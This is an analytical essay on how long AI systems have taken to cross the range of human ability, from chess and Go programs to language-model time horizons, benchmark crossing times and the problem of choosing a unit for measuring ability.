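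Chess programs kept improving at much the same rate for about thirteen years after they passed the best humans, and then the rate roughly halved. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also looked for sudden jumps on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came when the testers introduced faster computers and a much better version of Rybka at the same time.

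The ratings of Thompson and colleagues come from games between programs and people before 2006, and from games between programs after 2006. That switch could hide a change in the true rate of improvement. Pohl thinks that realistic human ratings no longer exist for chess programs and calls his own figures "Celo", for computer Elo. Stockfish 18 alone has a rating of 3875 on his list and between 3553 and 3665 on the Computer Chess Index, depending on how much time it is given. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3829 and 4093 in two forms of chess with altered starting positions. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from any of these ratings would not reliably measure the program's lead over him.

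The chess engine Stockfish is still improving. Its team measured a gain of up to 46 Elo points for version 18, released in January 2026, and up to 44 more for version 19, released in September. By late November, Pohl had rated the latest test build 15 points above version 19.

The slowdown since about 2020 may have more to do with chess than with the programmers. When both sides play almost perfectly, nearly every game is a draw, so a better program has few chances to win. Pohl uses openings designed to prevent draws, yet 63% of his 39,000 games were drawn, and Black won only 41. The gains are also smaller in slower games. From version 8 to version 18, Stockfish gained 521 points in very fast games but only 356 in the slowest ones that Computer Chess Index ran, as we would expect if more time brings every version closer to perfect play. Perfect play is already possible in draughts, because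 researchers worked out in 2007 how either side can always force a draw.

### Go's slow climb and sudden finish

Go programs took over thirty years to cross the human range, and they spent most of that time at amateur levels. In 1997 the world's best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2006 a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, made programs much stronger, and they reached advanced amateur level on a small board.

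In 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Less than two years later it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Go programs therefore took almost three decades to improve from beginner to weak professional, then a year or two to reach the top.

Thompson and colleagues calculate that Go programs have gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version that learned entirely from games against itself, won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke in May. That result puts it about 360 points higher, a five-month gain that would take over four years at the average rate. Thompson and colleagues list AlphaGo Zero at 5135 and the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3800. That gap equals about sixteen years of progress at the average rate, though a rating earned against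 other programs may not be comparable with a human one.

Some of this jump came from more computing power. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. But computing power explains only 49% of the variation in strength among Go programs, compared with 88% in chess, so new methods seem to have mattered more in Go. A commenter under *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* suggests that AlphaGo had learned which moves to ignore, whereas older programs spent most of their time on long sequences of terrible moves.

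### What computing power bought

In a Princeton CITP post on computer chess, the computer scientist Edward Felten notes that algorithms were improving exponentially as well as hardware. Chess programs still improved at a steady rate because the number of positions they must examine grows quickly as they look further ahead. If each side has ten possible moves, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four half-moves ahead and a million to look six ahead, so a computer a hundred times as fast sees only two half-moves further.

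Several people have measured how much strength a doubling of computing power adds.

| Programs | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle, late 1970s | about 100 |
| Deep Blue, as its designers planned it | 60 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 74 |
| Houdini 3, from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move | 303 |
| Houdini 3, from 2 to 4 million positions a move | 79 |

The estimate for Belle comes from its co-creator, Ken Thompson. The next three come from Neil Thompson and his colleagues, who express them per tenfold increase. The last two come from an experiment posted online, in which the 2013 program Houdini 3 played against copies of itself that could search only half as many positions.

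Each doubling of computer speed, then, helps a given program less than the one before. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass claims that a doubling used to add about 70 Elo points in chess and now adds almost none for the top programs. The long-run record looks steadier because programmers kept writing better programs that could use the extra speed.

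Programs that learn by playing against themselves show the same pattern more clearly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), their Elo rating in the board game Hex rose smoothly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Jones had wondered whether ratings would spike suddenly, as if a program had discovered some key insight, but found no such spikes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the gain per doubling of computing power was the same on every board size, and that other researchers found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago.

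Jones also describes a toy model in which players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computing power of an opponent gets twice as many draws and wins two games in three, which corresponds to a 120-point Elo advantage. Exponential growth in computing power therefore makes Elo rise linearly, even though the game involves no intelligence.

It is less clear how much of the progress in chess came from hardware. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year. But software was improving over the same years, so some of the gain attributed to computing power came from software. Between 2016 and 2026, Stockfish gained 38 points a year on an unchanged processor, from software alone. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study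 which found that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer.

### Uneven skills and uncharted tasks

Some evidence supports Alexander's idea that machines linger at human level because their strengths and weaknesses average out. People were still better than computers at parts of chess long after Deep Blue, and for a time a person and a computer together played better than either alone. An early poker program, PsOpti, confused most opponents with its unconventional play but lost to a professional who noticed that it never adapted to him. On ImageNet, people mostly confused similar dog breeds or missed categories they didn't know existed, while the first machine to beat them made mistakes on photographs that had to be understood in context.

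But averaging alone doesn't make a crossing slow. Suppose a task needs five skills, and a machine improves steadily at each, taking four years to cross the human range. It enters that range on the first skill in year 0 and on another every eight years, reaching the fifth in year 32. The simple average of the five scores also takes four years to cross, from year 16 to year 20, because very high scores on the early skills offset low scores on the late ones.

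The crossing becomes long only if strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. If gains in each skill count only within the human range, the same machine takes 36 years to cross. Driving is probably like this, since perfect reflexes don't help a car that fails to recognise a deer. Chess is partly like this, because one blunder can lose a game however good the other moves were. So the theory works better for some tasks than Alexander allowed, but we would need to know how the skills combine.

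He was also puzzled that searching millions of moves so often works about as well as good human judgment. A commenter, alexsloat, replied that people only bother to compare humans with computers in fields where the two are about equally good, and that nobody holds such contests in compiling spreadsheets or political glad-handing.

This selection effect could be large. If machines took one year to cross the human range on each of 90 tasks and 40 years on each of 10 others, all starting at random times, then about 82% of the tasks inside the range at a typical moment would be slow ones, though only 10% of all tasks are slow. A search for close contests would therefore find mostly slow tasks. AI Impacts acknowledges that it hasn't looked into arithmetic, one of the fast exceptions, closely enough to include it.

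This objection applies less to chess than it seems to, because Turing and the mathematician Claude Shannon chose chess as a test of machine thinking around 1950, when nobody could have known that the contest between people and machines would last for decades.

### Whether the range is narrow in engineering effort

Game-playing machines spent a long time inside the human range. If it took little engineering to get from a weak human to the best one, we would expect them to spend most of their time below that range and very little inside it. Crossing the range in chess looks just as long in computing power as in years. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, going from 800 to 2882 takes about 400 million times as much computing power, if software improves alongside it as it did in the past.

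The same range is much easier to cross once a good program exists. Houdini 3's rating rose from about 1280 to about 2910 when it searched 256 times as many positions, though games between copies of one program may exaggerate the difference. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and passed the best humans within hours. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* doesn't count those hours as a crossing time, because programs as good as weak humans had existed for decades, but it allows that the hours may be more relevant to forecasts. That seems right, since the decades include the time it took to invent good methods and build fast computers, while the hours measure how long one good method needs once the computers exist.

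These crossings are also hard to compare with the gap in intelligence between animals and people. The first complete chess program seems to have played at beginner level, because a human beginner isn't much better than someone who merely knows the rules. Chess therefore has almost no range below human level, so the short time machines spent there isn't evidence of how far a mouse is from a person.

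Image recognition is a better test, since animals can see, and its record looks more like Yudkowsky's diagram, with a long approach to the human range and a quick crossing. AlexNet entered the range by cutting the best error rate from about 26% the previous year to around 16%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this was less than ten years' worth of earlier progress, but had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The crossing was probably also short partly because the range ends at a trained person whose odds of a correct answer were only about 4.4 times the median beginner's. In chess, Carlsen's winning odds are 160,000 times those of a beginner rated 800, though these are different kinds of odds.

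Board games may be a poor guide to general ability for other reasons. They have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games at no risk. Chess, draughts and Go programs also relied on similar search methods, so the three long crossings aren't fully independent evidence. The best players have trained for most of their lives, which extends the top of the human range. AI Impacts suggests that general intelligence might behave differently because training makes less difference to it.

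The television quiz *Jeopardy!* is one of the few cases that tests broad knowledge. IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings, one of the best, in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that the whole human range is at least four times as wide as the gap between those champions and Jennings, so crossing it would take about a decade or more. However, nobody measured how programs did against ordinary contestants.

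## How language models have moved through the human range

Chess and Go programs each do one thing, so we can learn little about broad ability from their records. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task people can put into words. On several tests they have passed weak, average and expert people in turn, mostly since 2020.

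### Time horizons from two seconds to 27 hours

The longest record is METR's series of time horizons. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces it back to GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
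| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public model | by November 2026 | 27 hours |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later, or one doubling every 4.2 months. The two doubling times needn't match exactly, because the first comes from a trend and the second from two noisy measurements on different sets of tasks.

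A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth a year. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026. The post had predicted the slowdown would come once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) took up a large share of computing budgets.

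So this record isn't a straight line that needs explaining. The horizon curves sharply upwards on an ordinary graph, and even on a logarithmic axis the line has become steeper. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend did. It also rejects an S-curve, on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing. (Ge and colleagues, who fitted one anyway, thought the data couldn't rule it out.)

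The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress at the current pace. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could establish an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in its November update it added much longer tasks.

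The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis without treating them as exact. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length, as could happen if METR's strongest programmers did the hardest tasks, would make the estimated doubling time wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

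### Where the long horizons stop

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't show where the model falls in the range of human ability. That requires comparing models with people on the same work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

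METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, though time horizons were longer in some areas than in others. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help.

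| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

In October, agents at OpenAI were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon there was a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of METR's best figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap when the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. By his calculation, that horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it can be up to ten times as fast.

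Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the benchmark ones. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks only partly support this. If the odds of success rise in proportion to the horizon, as in the simplest version of METR's formula, the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months between March and October, which is not much slower than every 3.6 months. Researchers may also have handed over harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

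### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects. Ho and colleagues found a yearly gain of 0.55 units (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in the autumn of 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in about 15 months. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so this gain would amount to a doubling about every three months.

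The index rises in a fairly straight line, but the line gets steeper in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this steepening was more than noise. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch then checked how well each curve predicted results for later models that were not used to fit it.

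On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

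WeirdML gives some support to Gregory Lewis's suspicion that a change in the tests produced the bend. Progress sped up on the three measures that each combine sets of problems of very different difficulty, but held steady on WeirdML, which is a single test. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overrates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them yet. This could inflate the scores of the first models to succeed on those benchmarks, at least until more results come in.

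The evidence that the tests matter is stronger for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

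Nguyen and Fithian don't apply this to the 2024 bend, but the dates match. The best horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, and o1 reached 40 minutes that December. Models crossed almost the whole flat stretch in those nine months, so their horizons would have risen sharply even if their underlying ability had improved no faster than before.

This can't be the full explanation, because the pace stayed high afterwards. The horizon doubled about every 4.3 months between o1 and the best model of November 2026, on tasks where the relationship is close to METR's assumption. Epoch's other explanation for WeirdML is also plausible: companies have aimed reinforcement learning at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has trained models for WeirdML's odd restrictions. Epoch also had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is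 too little to rule out an acceleration. On balance the acceleration looks real for mathematics and programming, though the time-horizon graph probably exaggerates how sudden it was. There is little evidence either way for work that a computer can't check.

A second dispute of the same kind concerns Anthropic, where AI now does part of the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no change of pace, could explain the public models' scores. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*,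 dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

### Crossing times on tests that people have taken

To estimate a crossing time, we need scores for weak and strong people on the same test, and few tests have both. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected both kinds of score for MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MATH, which has problems from school competitions.

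| Test | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Untrained people, 34.5% (AI above this by September 2020) | Estimated expert level, 89.8% (December 2023) | About 3 years |
| MATH | A student who disliked mathematics, 40% (June 2022) | A three-time Olympiad gold medallist, 90% (September 2024) | About 2 years |
| Competitive programming | Bottom 5% of an online league (March 2023) | Best team at the world student final (September 2025) | 2.5 years |
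| Medical exam questions | Pass mark, about 60% (December 2022) | Level that Google called expert, about 85% (spring 2023) | Under 6 months |
| Forecasting | Median member of the public (after late 2024) | Superforecasters (projected for November 2026) | About 2 years, if the projection holds |

These times are far shorter than the decades that chess, Go and draughts programs took. The human scores on MATH are rough because each person did only 20 problems, which gives the student's 40% a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Test questions also leak into the text that models are trained on, which can make a crossing look faster than it was.

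Programming gives the best comparison with chess, because the online league Codeforces uses ratings much like Elo's. OpenAI reported a rating of 392 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 2,700 for o3 in December 2024. Chess programs took 49 years to cross a slightly narrower range, from 800 to 2882. But o3 was still more than 1,000 points below the best human programmers. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11.

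Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, are all far above the average person, so AI results there cover only the top of the human range in contest mathematics. Google DeepMind's system earned a silver-medal score in 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold in 2025. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had got full marks. Seven of that year's 666 human contestants did the same. AI therefore took about two years to go from silver to a perfect score.

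The medical exam has the opposite problem, because passing it already takes years of training, so the six months leave out most of the range. Answering set questions is also only part of a doctor's job. In a harder test that Microsoft AI published in October 2026, its system and general physicians had to question simulated patients and order medical tests. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for the physicians, and in 80% of more typical cases, against 47%. The system has clearly passed the average generalist on this task, but the study doesn't show when it did so or how it compares with the best specialist in each field.

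Language models may still be moving through the human range in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute asks models and people for the probabilities of future events. When it launched its test in 2024, the median member of the public outperformed every model. A year later the best model had an error score of about 0.10, which was better than the public's but worse than the 0.08 scored by *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at prediction. The institute extended the trend as a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

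### What ARC-AGI-3 can show

The fastest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

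AI's score rose from below 1% to 79% in eight months, covering most of the scale. If we treat the score as a success rate, the odds of success grew at least 370-fold, doubling in less than a month on average. But we don't know how the underlying abilities were growing before then. If the odds had grown at the same rate over the previous eight months, the score would have started that period at about 0.003%, which no practical test could distinguish from zero. So AI might have improved steadily for a long time before the score moved. Near 100%, large gains in the odds would also barely change the score.

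A bounded score can therefore show when AI passes a mark, and which of two models is ahead if neither is near the top or bottom of the scale. It can't show whether ability grew linearly or exponentially, especially from only two dates. The eight months are the time AI took to get from near zero towards ordinary human performance. They aren't a crossing time in the sense used for chess, because no range from weak to expert players has been published in this case.

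### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user of X called julianboolean_ wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of "youthful idealism", but he defended the rest of the picture. He wrote that the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject, presumably the one about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

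Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years. In the evenly spaced diagram that Yudkowsky had criticised in 2008, four of the six steps from mouse to Einstein lie between the village idiot and Einstein, so AI progressing at a steady pace would spend two thirds of the time there. The 7% figure is much closer to his bunched version. But the share depends heavily on which years and which abilities are counted. AI had very little computing power in its early decades, and chess programs spent most of the same 75 years within the human range at chess.

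People who discussed the exchange online disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always read the diagram as a claim about the vast range of intelligence above Einstein, which no recent result could refute. Yudkowsky joined the discussion and said his mistake had been about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

### Why the crossing has taken years

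One participant in that discussion attributed the slow crossing to the way language models learn. The models train by predicting human writing, and the internet holds an enormous amount of ordinary writing but very little by geniuses. Training could therefore take a model from nothing to roughly human level within months, after which each further step would need new research. On this account, the human range could still be narrow even though models were crossing it slowly. Another participant replied that progress had not slowed. Time horizons had kept growing after companies stopped relying mainly on bigger training runs, if anything a little faster than before.

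OpenAI has since published figures on how well its models predict unseen text after initial training alone, and they fit parts of both views. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that this ability barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. So learning from human text did seem to stall at around human level, but overall progress continued through another kind of training. Prediction began improving again with GPT-5.3. The measurements are imperfect, because OpenAI used a small sample of text and changed how its models divide words. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact.

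A second explanation is that models make up for modest intelligence with immense knowledge. They have read far more than any person, including many worked solutions, and this may hide how slowly they learn. If extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence would, models will cross the human range slowly even if the gap in intelligence between people is small. The participant who proposed this wasn't confident of it, and suggested learning speed as a test. A person gets much better at chess after 1,000 games, while a program that starts from scratch hardly improves.

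One reply was that nobody has tried very hard to make game programs learn from few games, because practice games are so easy to generate. Their networks are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, which are smaller than brains, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. The same person doubted that intelligence and knowledge can be separated. Herrmann and colleagues found that young children outperform chimpanzees mainly at copying and learning from others, so much of what we call human intelligence may itself be knowledge acquired from other people. This seems a fair objection to the explanation as a theory of minds, but it matters less for crossing times, which depend on what a machine can do, however it learned.

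Several people said that AI's abilities are too uneven for it to cross the human range at a single point. A model can be worse than the village idiot at some things and better than Einstein at others, and look like a fairly competent person on average. The evidence for this unevenness is good. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

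Differences in AI's ability across kinds of work can also slow its overall crossing of the human range. Suppose time horizons are 1,000 times longer in the work AI does best than in the work it does worst, and all grow tenfold a year. AI would then reach any given task length in its worst area three years after its best, so the overall crossing would take years even if AI crossed the human range in each area within months. The timing would also depend on the work in question. AI as good as the weakest tutor or therapist may have arrived years before AI that can replace the weakest employee in a job that takes weeks of planning.

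The last defence was that a few years is still a short time. One participant said that even if it took another ten years, including a slump in AI research, progress would look close to a vertical line in the history of intelligence. Others thought this changed the original prediction. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a local jump in ability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Scott Alexander had described a *hard takeoff* as one in which an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1st and by February 1st has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

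Five years is therefore much shorter than the 49 years that chess took, but it is also much longer than a month, so the development of language models so far doesn't fit the predictions of a jump within weeks. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders answer that language models aren't the kind of AI he meant, and that a system that really thinks as people do will still go quickly from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein. The record of language models can't refute this claim, because it is about a kind of AI that they say doesn't exist yet.

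## What data would tell linear from exponential progress

Records of games and language models show how long machines took to cross the human range, but the crossing time alone can't show whether ability grew linearly or exponentially. A long crossing could mean that growth was slow or that the range is wide. Telling these two explanations apart requires evidence from outside the human range, measured on a scale chosen without looking at the trend.

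### Four rival models

Growth may be linear or exponential and the human range may be wide or narrow, so there are four combinations to compare. Suppose AI reaches the weakest person's score, B, at time zero. After t years, its ability is B + kt under linear growth, where k is the gain per year, and B · e^(gt) under exponential growth, where g is the growth rate.

The table shows the predictions for one set of numbers. The wide range is Alexander's, from 50 to 200, and the narrow range is from 100 to 102. The mouse scores 10 in both cases. Times are in multiples of the crossing time, so they hold at any speed of progress.

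| Prediction | Exponential, narrow range | Linear, wide range | Exponential, wide range | Linear, narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the top of the human range, compared with the bottom | 1.02 times | the same | 4 times | the same |
| Share of the time from mouse to best human spent in the human range | 1% | 79% | 46% | 2% |
| Time at animal levels, from mouse to weakest human | 116 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 45 |
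| Slope at ten times the best human's score, compared with the best human's level | 10 times | the same | 10 times | the same |
| Time from the best human to ten times that score | 116 | 12 | 1.7 | 459 |

Linear progress inside the human range is evidence against only one of the four models, exponential growth across a wide range. The share of time AI spends inside the human range is a good indicator of how wide that range is, but it barely helps distinguish linear from exponential growth if the range is narrow.

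The best evidence for telling linear from exponential progress is how long AI takes to multiply its ability by ten at different levels. If the human range is narrow, exponential growth takes as long to go from a tenth of human level to human level as from human level to ten times that, while linear growth takes about ten times as long for the second rise. Reliable dates for those three levels would distinguish the two better than the roughly 800 scores needed to see the curve of exponential growth within a range only 10% wide.

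### Why the unit has to come before the trend

The table assumes that we know everyone's score on a scale with a true zero. Researchers observe something closer to a list of dates on which AI reached various levels, and those dates stay the same whatever numbers we assign to the levels.

Replacing every score with its base-2 logarithm turns exponential growth across the wide range into linear growth. The mouse now scores 3.3, the weakest person 5.6 and the best person 7.6, so the width ratio falls from 4 to 1.35. AI still spends 46% of the time in the human range. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Both descriptions match every possible observation, so more observations of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

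The same thing happens with real AI scores. Ho and colleagues found that this formula converts their capability score C into a time horizon in minutes fairly well:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula converts GPT-4's score into about four minutes and GPT-5's into about three hours. A steady gain of 0.55 points a year becomes 7.6-fold growth a year, even though the models are the same.

The unit of ability has to come from something other than the trend. We know that two metres is twice one metre because we can lay two one-metre rods end to end. A unit of ability needs a similar operation that works from mice to machines far more capable than us.

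### Candidate units

| Unit | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed | How much computation it takes to train a system to a given level | Better algorithms keep lowering the requirement, and nobody has an agreed figure for animals or people |
| Training examples needed | How quickly a system learns something new | Adults and pre-trained models bring years or terabytes of earlier learning to their first example |
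| Cost | How much money it takes to build or run a system | Prices of chips and electricity change for reasons unrelated to ability |
| Human working time | How long a task an AI can complete | A task that takes twice as long needn't be twice as hard, and animals can't attempt most of the tasks |
| Error rate | How reliable a system is | It depends on the questions, and faulty questions stop it from reaching zero |

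Computing power has a true zero and can keep growing well past human level. Ho and colleagues relate it to capability, C, with the equation C = k · ln F + b, where F is the computation used in training and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k at about 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. This implies that the computation needed to reach a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year, although their estimates ranged from no fall to fiftyfold.

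A unit that shrinks by five sixths every year isn't much use, so researchers would have to hold algorithms fixed at one date, much as economists use the prices of one year. With algorithms fixed, a year's gain of 0.55 points would take about 26 times as much computation. Progress in this unit is necessarily exponential because the formula makes C a logarithm of computing power. The unit also measures what goes into a system, which may not be proportional to what the system can do.

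Comparisons over short periods are especially likely to mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Ho and colleagues point out that treating this as one month of progress in algorithms would imply a 5^12-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold.

Human working time is easier to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian propose several checks for such a unit, including whether it predicts how hard tasks are for AI and whether equal steps mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. On METR's software tasks, working time predicts difficulty well overall, but it fails the equal-steps check because of the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

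They also plotted their model's abstract ability scores without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published trend, and closer to it than their improved time horizons were. METR's straight line on a logarithmic axis may therefore be tracking an ability score whose unit is as arbitrary as that of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Time at least allows a version of the metre-rod test. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks and runs the same risk of failure in every minute. It should then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two such hours in a row. METR's formula with a slope of 1 would give a third. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both kinds of formula on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The models ranked alike under both, and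 the horizons were similar in size, so both formulas are plausible descriptions there. The horizons also depend on the choice of human baseline and the family of tasks, according to the paper.

Even with a good unit, the measurements can be imprecise. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Statistical choices can also distort the trend. An error that lowers the horizons of weak models and raises those of strong ones makes growth look faster than it was. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a mistake in METR's fitting method tended to do this until METR corrected it in March 2026.

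### Giving animals, people and machines the same task

A cross-species scale needs a task that every species and machine can attempt. The Animal-AI Testbed, a simulated arena with 300 tasks, comes closest. In these tasks, mostly adapted from laboratory experiments on animals, a player looks for food by going around walls, remembering where the food rolled or using blocks as tools. Developers who entered programs in a 2019 competition knew which objects might appear but not what the tasks would be.

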